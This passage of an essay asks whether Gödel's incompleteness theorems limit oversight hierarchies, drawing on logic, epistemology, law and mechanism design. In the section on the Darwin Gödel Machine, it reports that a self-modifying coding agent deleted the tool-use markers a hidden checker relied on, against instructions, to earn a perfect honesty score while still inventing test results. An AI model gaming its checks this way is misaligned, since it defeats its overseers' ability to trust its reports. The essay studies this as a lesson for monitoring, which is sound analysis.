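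2. If the program finds a counterexample, it puts a rogue theory on the list, consisting of U together with Con(U).
3. If the conjecture is false, U therefore contains Con(U) and proves its own consistency. By the second theorem, U is then inconsistent. PA can prove this whole conditional.
4. The next stage adds Con(U) as an axiom. From this and step 3, it follows that the conjecture is true.

If the conjecture is true, the rogue theory never appears, U is the ordinary PA_ω, and the proof is sound. But to know that U is the ordinary PA_ω, we have to know that the conjecture is true. Turing commented that "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value". He explained that anyone who proved Fermat's last theorem this way would really have assumed it when they accepted the route.

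In 1962, Solomon Feferman showed that Turing's axioms do not reach every true arithmetical sentence, but that a stronger kind does. For each property, the stronger axiom states that, for every number n, if the previous theory proves that n has the property, then n has it. More complicated sentences need longer sequences. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger calculated the lengths in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024). For a true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that every z passes a given check", a suitably described sequence of length ω + 1 is enough. Two more alternations of "every" and "some" raise the length to ω² + 1.

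The difficulty now lies in choosing a route. Once we fix a route and a stopping point, a program can list all the resulting axioms, so the theory has its own Gödel sentence. Pakhomov and colleagues note that for this reason no single route of this kind proves every true Π1 sentence. Turing showed that no mechanical method can always tell a genuine route from a defective one. Some endless paths prove every arithmetical truth, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths.

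Adding consistency statements can nevertheless expose a mistake. M, for example, is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Since M contains PA, it also proves that M is inconsistent. A reasoner who uses M and trusts it enough to add Con(M) gets a contradiction at once, and so learns from inside the frame that something is wrong. Other false axioms are not exposed this way. If ZFC is consistent, then PA plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" proves a false statement about numbers, but adding the statement that this theory is consistent produces no contradiction.

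### Right in the end, without knowing when

A reasoner can also revise answers instead of axioms. In 1965, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times. Only the last answer counts, and the procedure does not have to mark it as the last.

Such a procedure solves the halting problem. Given a program, it first outputs the answer "runs forever" and then runs the program. If the program stops, the procedure changes its answer to "stops". The answer changes at most once, and the final answer is always right. But if the program is still running after a billion steps, nobody can tell from the procedure whether "runs forever" is the final answer.

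The same method works for consistency if the procedure answers "consistent" until it finds a contradiction. A checker much weaker than ZFC can therefore eventually settle on the right answer about a theory whose consistency it can never certify. But no trial-and-error procedure can settle on the right answer, for every program, about whether that program stops on every possible input.

A procedure that revises a whole theory can arrive at one that is consistent and complete but false. Suppose it goes through a list of all arithmetical sentences, provisionally adding each one to PA while searching for contradictions. When it finds a contradiction, it takes the sentence involved that comes latest in the list, replaces it with its negation, and reconsiders everything after it. If PA is consistent, the procedure eventually settles on either each sentence or its negation, and the final theory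 is consistent. By the first theorem, no program could list this theory without ever retracting a sentence. But if the list begins with "PA is inconsistent", the false axiom of M, the procedure keeps it forever, because PA never refutes it.

### Rebuilding a frame while using it

Philosophers have asked the same questions about human knowledge, where nobody can write out the axioms. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston considered how we might show that our senses are reliable. We could collect many cases in which somebody seemed to see something and it was really there. The conclusion would not be among the premises, so the argument would not beg the question in the ordinary way. But we would have to rely on our senses, the faculty we are testing, to find out what was really there.

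Alston thought such an argument could still support its conclusion if the senses are in fact reliable. But the same kind of argument can be made for an unreliable source, since a fortune-teller can use a crystal ball to confirm that the crystal ball is always right. Similarly, if the caretaker compared 500 readings from the charity's faulty thermostat with the thermometer inside it, all 500 would agree, even though that thermometer reads two degrees high.

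This limits what we can certify, but we can still detect errors. A straight stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, so sight and touch cannot both be right about its shape. We can notice this without first showing that either sense is reliable.

The Vienna Circle philosopher Otto Neurath gave the best-known picture of how people repair such faults. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), he compared us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Similarly, we can question any belief by relying on the others, but we cannot question all of them at once. Neurath applied this even to reports of observations. When a new report contradicts what we already accept, we may reject the report or change the older beliefs, and the contradiction does not determine which.

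His picture suggests that an auditor can find fault with one clause of the rulebook by using the others. For example, the clause that treats payments to board members' firms as ordinary purchases is hard to reconcile with another that requires competitive quotes. The method works less well when all the parts share a flaw. If the charity calibrated all its thermometers against one bad one, comparing them with each other would not reveal the error.

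Karl Popper was more optimistic. In his essay "The Myth of the Framework", he rejected the belief that people cannot argue productively unless they share their basic assumptions. He thought a discussion between people with very different assumptions is harder but can teach them more. A critic can draw out a theory's consequences and ask whether its supporters are willing to accept them. This doesn't require the critic to prove the theory's foundations wrong or to have secure foundations. Popper admitted that we are always inside some framework, but held that we can break out of it into a roomier one whenever we try.

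On this view, the auditor can best notice a fault in the rulebook by arguing with someone who uses a different one, such as an auditor from another charity. The visitor might ask whether the board would be happy for donors to read about a payment to the treasurer's brother. This works only if the board finds that consequence unacceptable. Popper's method also needs a critic, which premise 5 excludes by assumption.

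Rudolf Carnap doubted that a framework can be mistaken the way a belief can. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he distinguished questions inside a framework from questions about it. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is a question inside the framework of numbers, whose rules supply the answer. "Do numbers really exist?", asked before we adopt any such rules, has no true or false answer. The sensible question about a framework is whether to use it, and we decide by how simple and fruitful it is for our purposes.

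In the charity, whether the rulebook counts this payment as an ordinary purchase is an inside question. Whether it should is a question about the rulebook, which the members can answer by deciding what they want the rules to achieve. On Carnap's view, a bad clause is impractical rather than false. But Carnap's frameworks are languages, whereas a fixed frame in the sense of premise 5 also contains factual beliefs. Whether the treasurer's brother owns the firm does not depend on which rulebook is convenient. W. V. Quine objected more generally that no sharp line separates choosing a language from changing our beliefs, since we revise both to fit experience.

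### A machine that waits for proof

AI researchers have designed programs that revise themselves under very different rules. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described one that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and the reward it should maximise.
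2. While one part of the code deals with the outside world, another generates candidate rewrites and searches for proofs about them.
3. The program adopts a rewrite once it has proved that switching now has higher expected value than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of searching for something better.

Because of this last comparison, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the resources available. He acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. It can rewrite its own proof searcher, but only after the existing searcher proves that the change is an improvement.

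A false axiom can make a valid proof dangerous. Suppose a payment program has an axiom that the bank carries out every instruction exactly once. It could prove that deleting its own check for duplicate payments saves time without losing money. If the bank sometimes pays twice, deleting the check loses money. Once a bank statement contradicts the axiom, the program could prove anything, including that any rewrite of itself is an improvement. Schmidhuber's design permits axioms that give probabilities, which avoid the contradiction, but somebody still has to choose them well.

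### A machine that tests instead

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the demand for proof because most changes to an AI system cannot be proven beneficial in practice. Their system improves a coding agent by changing the Python code that gives the agent's language model its tools and working methods. The language model itself stays the same.

The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round it picks an agent, favouring high scorers with few descendants. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if that agent can still edit code.

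After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20.0 per cent for the original agent. Its improvements included replacing one piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and making several attempts before choosing the best. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The gap suggests that some of the apparent gain came from selecting agents that happened to do well on those 50 tasks.

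Much of the gain was real, though. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent's code with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent when the same model ran in the original code. The gains transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, but the one that had developed on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the original.

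The archive helped because it let the system keep agents that seemed worse than their parents. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents. When the researchers made the system build only on its latest agent, a bad change held back everything after it. Progress also soon slowed when they had the original agent make every change.

A test can mislead in a way that a proof from true axioms cannot. In one case the researchers describe, the language model sometimes wrote text that looked like test results when it had run no test. To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever the model really used a tool. If the model then imitated a tool in its ordinary text, it tended to copy the markers too, and a hidden checker looked for them there. The researchers ran the system for 150 rounds with a score that rewarded agents for not inventing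 results, with a maximum of 2.

One agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It removed the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker had nothing to detect even though the model still invented results. The researchers report that this kind of gaming was more common when the agents could see the checking program.

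The cheating agent's score did not distinguish it from a perfect one, but people could find the evidence by reading the change to its code, which the archive had kept. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed frame, though a different one from Schmidhuber's. It can revise its tools and methods but not the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents or how the archive works. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring the use of a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

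Later systems move this boundary. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure defined over all of an agent's descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Any such system still needs a standard for what counts as improvement, and if it could rewrite that standard too, it could score perfectly by lowering it.

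### Does a human escape the limit?

It is tempting to say that a human overseer can see what no formal system can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for this in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument is short:

1. Suppose that the arithmetic a certain mathematician can prove is exactly what some formal theory T proves.
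2. The mathematician can see that T is consistent, and therefore that its Gödel sentence G is true.
3. T does not prove G.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that T cannot, which contradicts the supposition. Since T could be any formal theory, no machine matches the mathematician.

Penrose then inferred that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. According to the article *Alan Turing*, there is widespread disagreement about whether people really see that a Gödel sentence is true.

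Putnam had already identified the weak point, step 2, in 1960. The mathematician can prove only "if T is consistent, then G is true", and T proves that as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that T is consistent. This is plausible for a theory as familiar as PA, but the T in the argument has to capture everything the mathematician can prove, and it might take millions of pages to write out. Nobody can see at a glance that such a theory is consistent, and even Frege, a great logician, did not see that his own axioms were inconsistent.

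In 1967 Paul Benacerraf worked out how much of the argument holds. The theorems exclude only a machine that can prove both that its own theory is a particular T and that T is consistent. A mathematician might still be a machine and not know which one, or know which one and be unable to prove that it is consistent. Gödel himself, in a 1951 lecture, concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics or there are problems in arithmetic that no human could ever solve.

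Lucas answered that people are not inconsistent in the relevant sense, because they withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. But a machine can do that too. The trial-and-error procedure described earlier drops sentences that lead to contradictions, and no program can list the theory that the procedure finally settles on. The comparison favours humans only if we don't let the machine revise as they do.

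In his 1994 book, Penrose gives a subtler version, in which the mathematician reasons "if I am T, then T is sound, because I know that my own methods are sound". David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem lies in assuming one's own soundness. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner who can prove that everything they prove is true is inconsistent, whether or not they are a machine.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Anyone else can correctly assert it without having a mind superior to his, just as a weaker colleague could certify the program built around Alice.

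Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would be of little use to someone overseeing an AI system. The overseer would have to know which formal theory T describes the system, and nobody can extract one from a large neural network. Even with T, the overseer would learn only that one sentence about numbers is true, which would not reveal whether the system had, for example, paid the wrong supplier. A program with Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, among its axioms could also prove that sentence.

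### Who may set the goal

Li and colleagues also conclude that AI oversight needs human judgment. They begin with Turing's division of mathematical reasoning into ingenuity, which finds the useful steps within given rules, and intuition, which makes judgments that do not come from conscious reasoning. It takes intuition to recognise that a route through the theories is genuine. Li and colleagues compare this with an AI monitor that needs information from outside its record.

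The comparison does not show that people have a power that machines lack. Turing described intuitive judgments as "often, but by no means invariably correct". Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every system in a broad class, whether it will always keep its goal. They note that an outside judge who always got this right would have to do something no computer can do. They say that whether any human could do so needs a separate argument, which they do not offer.

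They base their case for human judgment on authority. They consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, and for each they define a principal, the person or institution entitled to set its goal. A machine with access to the right documents could explain what the charity meant by "urgent repairs", since this only supplies information. But deciding that the charity will no longer pay for repairs changes the goal, and a machine has no standing to do that, however well it reasons, unless the charity's rules grant it.

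A Canadian tribunal's ruling illustrates the point about responsibility. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot told customers, even though no employee had written it.

This argument avoids the objections to Lucas and Penrose, because it would hold even if every human mind were a computer. But it establishes less than the claim that human judgment is "ineliminable" suggests. Li and colleagues start from systems that answer to a person or an institution, so it follows almost directly that a person or an institution must authorise the systems' goals. They leave open whether the principal's goals are legitimate, which they say society has to judge. The right to set a goal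 also does not help anyone notice when a system has departed from it.

People often fail at that second task. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which humans and AI systems worked together. On average, the combination did better than the humans alone but worse than the better of the two alone. People sometimes miss an AI system's errors and sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A person who signs off a decision also needs the evidence, the time and the power to stop it, or they may take the blame for a decision they could not control. For these reasons, Li and colleagues recommend measuring how many errors human checks correct in the setting where people will use them.

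## Is an oversight hierarchy like a hierarchy of formal theories?

Gödel's theorems apply to consistent theories that contain enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Under premise 1 of the argument, a charity's board and its auditor are both theories of this kind. Under premise 6, whoever gives the orders also has the stronger theory. The comparison may therefore fail because the layers are not theories, or because a layer's rank is unrelated to the strength of its theory.

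The logician Torkel Franzén examined many comparisons like this in his 2005 book *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse*. In the chapter "Incompleteness Everywhere", he points out that people easily think the theorem applies outside mathematics because "consistent", "complete" and "system" have technical meanings in logic and other meanings in ordinary speech. Zach, a philosopher who reviewed the book, mentions an internet claim that Gödel proved the Bible either inconsistent or incomplete. The Bible is not a formal system of arithmetic, so the theorem does not apply to it.

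Writers on AI sometimes make the same mistake. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a 2024 paper by Banerjee and colleagues that uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a language model cannot verify its answers because its training set is incomplete. But a training set is incomplete because it lacks some facts, while in Gödel's theorem "incomplete" means that a theory neither proves nor refutes some sentence of its own language.

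Franzén did not think all such claims were nonsense. In a passage quoted in *Response / critical review of Franzen's Gödel book* (Koskensilta, 2012), he says that many of them occur naturally to people with very different backgrounds. The argument about oversight is probably one of these, so it is worth checking against each condition of the theorems.

### Do institutions and language models meet the conditions?

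A program could list the clauses of the charity's rulebook more easily than it could list what the auditor uses to apply them. If a clause allows "reasonable travel costs", the auditor relies on years of experience of what trips cost and which excuses are plausible. Nobody has written this knowledge down, and it changes with every audit.

A language model meets a version of this condition more easily. If we fix its random choices, the model is an ordinary program, so another program can give it sentences one at a time and list those it calls true. This list is still not a theory, because a theory contains everything that follows from its axioms, and a model may call two sentences true but reject an obvious consequence of them.

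People don't accept every consequence of their beliefs either, sometimes for good reason. Suppose the auditor is 95 per cent sure that each of 100 invoices is genuine, and that the possible errors are independent. The auditor may reasonably accept each invoice but not the conclusion that all 100 are genuine, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Courts also depart from deduction when a judge excludes a confession that the police obtained by force, because the jury then has to ignore whatever follows from it.

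Institutions also keep working when their rules contradict each other. The charity's two clauses about signatures conflict over urgent repairs, but this does not lead the charity to approve every payment, whereas an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. Lawyers have long had rules for resolving such conflicts. For example, a specific rule overrides a general one, and a later law overrides an earlier one.

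We could try to turn a language model into a theory by taking the sentences it calls true and adding all their consequences. If the model contradicts itself even once, the result is inconsistent, and the incompleteness theorems do not apply. If we leave out the consequences, we don't have a theory. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* also concludes that Gödel's theorems do not directly apply to a language model, whose "consistency" has no clear formal definition.

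Gödel's theorems do imply that a language model, like every other program, will fail to correctly answer some yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. But the same limit applies to a pocket calculator, and we can't infer from it whether one model can find a mistake in another's expense report.

The last condition is about subject matter. Suppose the board adds all the axioms of Peano arithmetic to its rulebook. If the rulebook is consistent, Gödel's theorem now applies, so there is an arithmetical sentence that the rulebook neither proves nor refutes. But the rules may still settle, for each possible payment, whether it is allowed. Zach describes a similar dispute about physics. Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking both claimed that Gödel's theorems rule out a complete physical theory, because such a theory would contain arithmetic. Franzén replied that the theorems show that the theory's arithmetical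 part is incomplete, which leaves open whether the theory describes the physical world completely.

Zach thinks Franzén sometimes dismisses respectable philosophical arguments too quickly. We would first have to decide what counts as a physical statement, but once such questions are precise, Gödel's theorems can sometimes help answer them. For oversight, we would have to name the theory each layer uses. That may be possible for two proof-checking programs, but nobody has done it for a board of trustees.

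### Debray's law of closed groups

Régis Debray, a French social critic, skipped this work in the best-known attempt to apply Gödel's theorem to politics. He wanted to explain why groups organise themselves around something sacred, such as a god or a dead founder. In *Critique of Political Reason*, published in French in 1981, he claimed to have found the "secret" of humanity's collective miseries in an extension of Gödel's theorem. He argued that an organised system has to be closed and that "no system can be closed by elements internal to that system alone", so a group needs something beyond itself to hold it together.

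Debray concluded from this that government of the people by the people is a logically contradictory operation, and that a society without any mystical element would fall apart. In an earlier book he had suggested that Gödel's second theorem helps to explain why the Soviet Union mummified Lenin and put him on display. The philosopher Michel Serres praised Debray's idea as the "Gödel–Debray principle" and applied it to the history of science.

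In *Fashionable Nonsense*, the physicists Sokal and Bricmont replied that there is no logical relationship between the theorem and sociology. Debray says that, by incompleteness, a set cannot be its own cause and so needs another. Sokal and Bricmont showed that one might equally conclude from this that the universe needs a cause outside itself and that God exists. Debray denies that God exists but does not explain why his principle does not lead to that conclusion.

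Sokal and Bricmont's main objection is that the theorem cannot prove Debray's claims about societies. It is about formal systems, so he is wrong if he is applying it directly to societies. If he means only an analogy, it may suggest an idea about societies, but he needs evidence about how people behave to support that idea. They add that citing the theorem makes his claims seem more permanent than they are. The theorem will still be true in a million years, but nobody knows what societies will look like by then.

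Gödel's theorem does not contain the idea of closure that Debray needs, either. The axioms and rules of a formal theory determine what it proves, with no help from outside. The theory lacks proofs of certain sentences, which is different from lacking a boundary. Ten people can also form a club, write its rules and vote on who may join. Debray could answer that even this club depends on a shared ideal or on the law. That might be true, but he would have to show it by studying clubs.

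In *Prodiges et vertiges de l'analogie* (1999), a book about the abuse of analogy, the philosopher Jacques Bouveresse objected that writers like Debray use Gödel's theorem without regard for the conditions that give it its meaning. The book includes a chapter on the "misfortunes of Gödel". Sokal and Bricmont wrote a commentary on the book that became the prologue to its Spanish edition.

Debray later became more cautious. In a 1996 lecture he said that "Gödelitis is a widespread disease" and that extending a scientific result beyond its own field can lead to gross errors. He described his own use of the theorem as "simply metaphorical or isomorphic". Sokal and Bricmont had sent him their criticisms before publishing them, and their discussion led to a published dialogue, *In the Shadow of Lights* (Debray and Bricmont, 2003).

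### What can an analogy establish?

Calling the comparison "metaphorical" is a very different defence from calling it "isomorphic". An isomorphism is an exact match between two structures, so if a society were isomorphic to a formal theory, any theorem about that structure would also hold for the society. A metaphor need not match in any particular respect, so no theorem carries over.

Engineers often rely on analogies between systems whose equations have the same form. The heat flowing through a wall equals the temperature difference divided by the wall's thermal resistance, and the current in a wire equals the voltage divided by its electrical resistance. An engineer can therefore add the thermal resistances of layers of insulation in the same way as the resistances of resistors in series. The analogy works because somebody has checked the equation for heat as well as for electricity.

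The best defence of the Gödel analogy for oversight is that it prompts good questions. Someone who has learned that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency may ask whether an audit merely applies the board's own definitions. Asking this could lead an auditor to the clause about payments to board members' firms, but the auditor would still have to read the clause and find such a payment.

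Another theorem shows that even the weak theory Q can confirm a contradiction in any inconsistent theory. Using this theorem as a model of oversight would suggest the opposite conclusion, that a junior clerk can always expose a contradictory board. Both theorems are true, so we need facts about boards and clerks to decide which is the better model.

Karpowicz limits his own comparison in this way. He models a language model's answer as an auction in which parts of the model, each with some knowledge, compete to influence the result. He then considers four properties of a good answer:

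- It truthfully reports what the parts know.
- It is no more confident than they justify.
- Every relevant part contributes.
- It is the best answer their knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that when a question makes the parts compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them has all four properties. He also compares his result with Gödel's, but offers the comparison as speculation and "not as premises or consequences of the formal theorems". His proof therefore doesn't depend on Gödel, whereas the argument about oversight has no other support for its claim of impossibility.

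### Can an amendment clause amend itself?

Law is a better candidate for comparison than Debray's societies, because legal systems have written rules, a hierarchy, and rules that refer to themselves. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross found a puzzle in this self-reference, which he set out most fully in a 1969 article in the journal *Mind*. Here is a simplified version:

1. A constitution's amendment clause makes an amendment valid if, and only if, three quarters of the states ratify it.
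2. Three quarters of the states ratify a new clause, under which two thirds are enough.
3. The new clause is valid because it follows from the old clause and the fact that enough states ratified it.
4. But the clauses contradict each other. An amendment that 70 per cent of the states ratify is valid under the new clause and invalid under the old one. We have deduced a conclusion that contradicts one of its own premises.

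Ross also objected to the self-reference. An amendment clause is part of the constitution, so it refers partly to itself. Clark explains in *Self Amendment Paradox* that Ross thought the clause was meaningless to the extent that it refers to itself, so nobody could use it to amend the clause itself.

But countries do amend their amendment clauses. In 1953 Danish voters approved a new constitution under a rule that required at least 45 per cent of the whole electorate to vote in favour. The vote passed this threshold by less than one percentage point, and the new constitution lowered it to 40 per cent for later amendments. Ross did not want to call such changes invalid, so he proposed that there is an unwritten rule behind the written one: obey the authority that the clause names until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*,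 calls this rule an invisible, immutable amendment clause.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of the puzzle in his 1964 essay "Self-Referring Laws". He argued that a law can refer partly to itself and still be meaningful, and that the two procedures do not conflict because the states use the old one until they replace it, and then use the new one.

We can build Hart's point about time into the rule itself: "At any moment, an amendment is valid if, and only if, it meets the conditions of the clause then in force." If the old clause is in force until 31 December and the new one from 1 January, there is no contradiction. The drawback is that the rule about which clause counts never changes, so it looks a lot like Ross's invisible clause.

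Hart's theory of law offers a way to avoid an unchangeable rule, because a legal system's most basic rule exists through officials accepting and using it, and it can change if they begin to accept another. Suber builds on this by distinguishing two models of legal change. In the inference model, which he attributes to Ross, an amendment is valid only if we can deduce its validity from existing law. In the acceptance model, its authority comes from the social fact that people accept it as law, so a self-amendment can be lawful even if the deduction fails.

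Suber claims that modus tollens, the step from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A", is not generally valid in law. If he is right, a legal system does not even meet the condition that a theory accepts everything that follows from its axioms. But one could accept Hart's answer about time without rejecting any rule of logic.

The acceptance model also reverses the picture in premise 6. The constitution is at the top of the legal hierarchy, but its authority depends on the officials and citizens below it rather than on a guarantee from a stronger theory above it.

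While preparing for his US citizenship examination in 1947, Gödel reportedly told his friend Oskar Morgenstern that he had found an inner contradiction in the Constitution that would allow the country to become a dictatorship legally. Morgenstern and Albert Einstein went with him to the hearing. When the judge said that what had happened in Austria could not happen in the United States, Gödel replied that he could prove it could, and the judge changed the subject.

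Morgenstern did not record what the flaw was. Suber suggests that Gödel noticed that Article V, the amendment clause, restricts how amendments pass but not what they may contain. (It does protect each state's equal vote in the Senate.) The legal scholar F. E. Guerra-Pujol suggests that the flaw was that Article V can be used to amend itself. At present, 38 of the 50 states must ratify an amendment. If 38 agreed to lower this number to 26, 26 could later ratify an amendment to abolish elections.

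The danger in both suggestions is that the rules permit too much, which has nothing to do with incompleteness. Anyone can see this danger by reading the text, so an applicant for citizenship with no authority over the Constitution could find a fault in it without proving anything about the legal system as a whole.

### Does Gödel's theorem make law indeterminate?

Lawyers have also disagreed about whether the incompleteness theorem shows that the law leaves some cases undecided. In "On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Law" (*Hastings Law Journal*, 1992), Mark Brown and Andrew Greenberg argued that it does, against the idea that judges could in principle derive every decision mechanically from legal rules. David Dow criticised this use of mathematics in the same journal the following year.

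A *Michigan Law Review* article, *Some Lesson About the Law From Self-Referential Problems in Mathematics*, defends the analogy between law and axiom systems. It concludes that Gödel's theorem "strongly suggests" that no legal system can contain a derivable rule for every situation. On this view, it is unfair to criticise a constitution for leaving questions open, because every constitution does.

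The conclusion about constitutions may well be right, but Gödel's theorem is poor support for it. A small legal system can cover every situation. For example, a car park could have a single rule that fines anyone who stays longer than two hours and permits everything else. The rule requires hardly any arithmetic, so the theorem does not apply.

Hart gave a better explanation of why real laws leave cases open. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly forbids cars, but it's unclear whether it forbids roller skates or a toy car. The word "vehicle" has no sharp boundary, and the people who wrote the rule didn't think of every case. They could add a definition that covers roller skates, but somebody would eventually bring something the definition doesn't settle.

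A court also has to reach a decision even when the law or the evidence doesn't settle the case. It can do this by putting the burden of proof on one side, which loses if it fails to make its case. A formal theory, by contrast, can leave a sentence undecided. A legislature could create a Gödelian case by allowing a licence only if a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers. Even then, a judge could refuse the licence because the applicant had not proved that no solution exists.

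### Authority without greater strength

Even if each layer did reason like a formal theory, the argument would still need premise 6, but ranking by authority works differently from ranking by strength. If one theory is stronger than a second, the second cannot be stronger than the first, whereas two groups often have authority over each other. As Beer learned from Allende, the people can be at both the bottom and the top of the same state. Voters choose a parliament, for example, and the parliament makes laws that bind the voters.

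Authority also varies with the subject. The charity's board can tell the auditor which accounts to examine but not what opinion to give on them. A stronger theory, by contrast, proves everything the weaker one does, whatever the subject.

Because authority works in these ways, people can correct their superiors even if they can't prove that those superiors reason badly. In an election, for example, voters can remove a government because they think it has done poorly or because they want a change. They don't have to demonstrate an error, and officials only have to count the votes correctly.

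Courts usually require reasons for a particular decision. In 2019 a private citizen, Gina Miller, challenged the British prime minister's advice to the Queen to suspend Parliament for five weeks. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the advice was unlawful, partly because the government had given the court no good reason for such a long suspension. The judges could rule on that advice without understanding politics better than the prime minister or certifying anything about his judgement in general.

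A whistleblower may have no formal power. Erika Cheung was a recent graduate working in a laboratory at Theranos, an American blood-testing company whose board included two former US secretaries of state. She saw the company's machines fail quality-control tests, which use samples with known values. Her managers did not fix the problem, and in 2015 she wrote to a federal regulator. Inspectors found serious faults, and in 2016 the regulator moved to revoke the laboratory's licence.

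The board had far more authority than Cheung, but she knew more about the blood tests. She also had reference information, because the correct values of the control samples did not come from the company's machines. Premise 6 fails here because the person with the decisive evidence was near the bottom of the hierarchy.

### Who guards the guardians?

Whoever checks the layer above may be lazy or corrupt. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this old problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?", whose title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal. Hurwicz helped found mechanism design, the study of rules that lead people with their own interests to a desired result. Such rules need enforcers, who may also break them. If every enforcer needs another enforcer, the chain seems to have no end.

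Hurwicz argued that the chain can stop when it reaches people who will do their duty even if nobody watches them. An institution can also arrange its guardians in a ring. If the members elect the board, the board employs the staff, and the staff report misconduct to the members, everyone has somebody watching them. The ring fails if all three groups collude, but the lack of a top doesn't by itself make it fail.

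This is an incentive problem, so a proof of consistency would not solve it. An auditor who understands every rule may still prefer not to do the work. The economist David Rahman showed in "But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?" (2012) how secret tests can give such an auditor a reason to do it.

Rahman opens with the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the bills every night and report any mismatch. If the staff are honest, the till always matches, so Bob can report "no shortage" without counting and nobody will notice. If Ann instead pays him for each shortage he reports, he can invent some. She solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortage, and on the others only if he does not.

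Suppose Ann takes money on 10 per cent of nights, Bob's nightly wage is £80, and counting costs him effort worth £5. His average reward for each strategy is as follows.

| What Bob does | Average pay | After the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports truthfully | £80 | £75 |
| Never counts and always reports "no shortage" | £72 | £72 |
| Never counts and always reports a shortage | £8 | £8 |

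Honest counting is best for Bob. In general, if the tests happen on a fraction q of nights, with q at most one half, the wage is w and counting costs c, then Bob does better by counting when

q × w > c.

The wage has to be more than £50 if tests happen on 10 per cent of nights, and more than £500 if they happen on 1 per cent. In Rahman's theory, the tests can be as rare as we like, provided that enough money depends on them. In practice, an employer can pay or withhold only a limited amount, so the tests cannot become too rare.

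To check Bob, Ann only has to know whether she took the money, which Bob doesn't know until he counts. She doesn't need to be better at accounting than he is. Her reference information takes the place of the stronger theory in the argument from Gödel. The calculation doesn't depend on her rank either, so a group of donors could use the same scheme on a charity's auditor if they controlled enough of the auditor's pay.

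The scheme can go wrong if the staff steal. When Bob finds a shortage that Ann did not cause, he loses his wage by reporting it. He cannot tell thefts from tests, so his choice depends on which is more likely. If staff steal on 2 per cent of the nights without a test, about 85 per cent of all shortages are tests, and Bob should report what he finds. If they steal on 20 per cent of those nights, only about 36 per cent of shortages are tests, and he does better by keeping quiet. Ann therefore needs theft to be rare, which Bob's counting helps to ensure, or she needs another way to reward him for finding it.

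Bob also has to trust Ann. She could save £80 by falsely claiming that she had taken money on a night when he reported no shortage. To prevent this, she could write down each evening whether she had taken any money and give the note in a sealed envelope to someone they both trust.

Secret tests can also show that a monitor is failing. In 2015 American news organisations reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Song's experiment with 150 planted errors measured AI reviewers in a similar way. But Ann's scheme changes Bob's behaviour because he wants the money. To change an AI monitor's behaviour, developers would have to use the test results in training, and the model might learn to recognise the tests instead of checking carefully.

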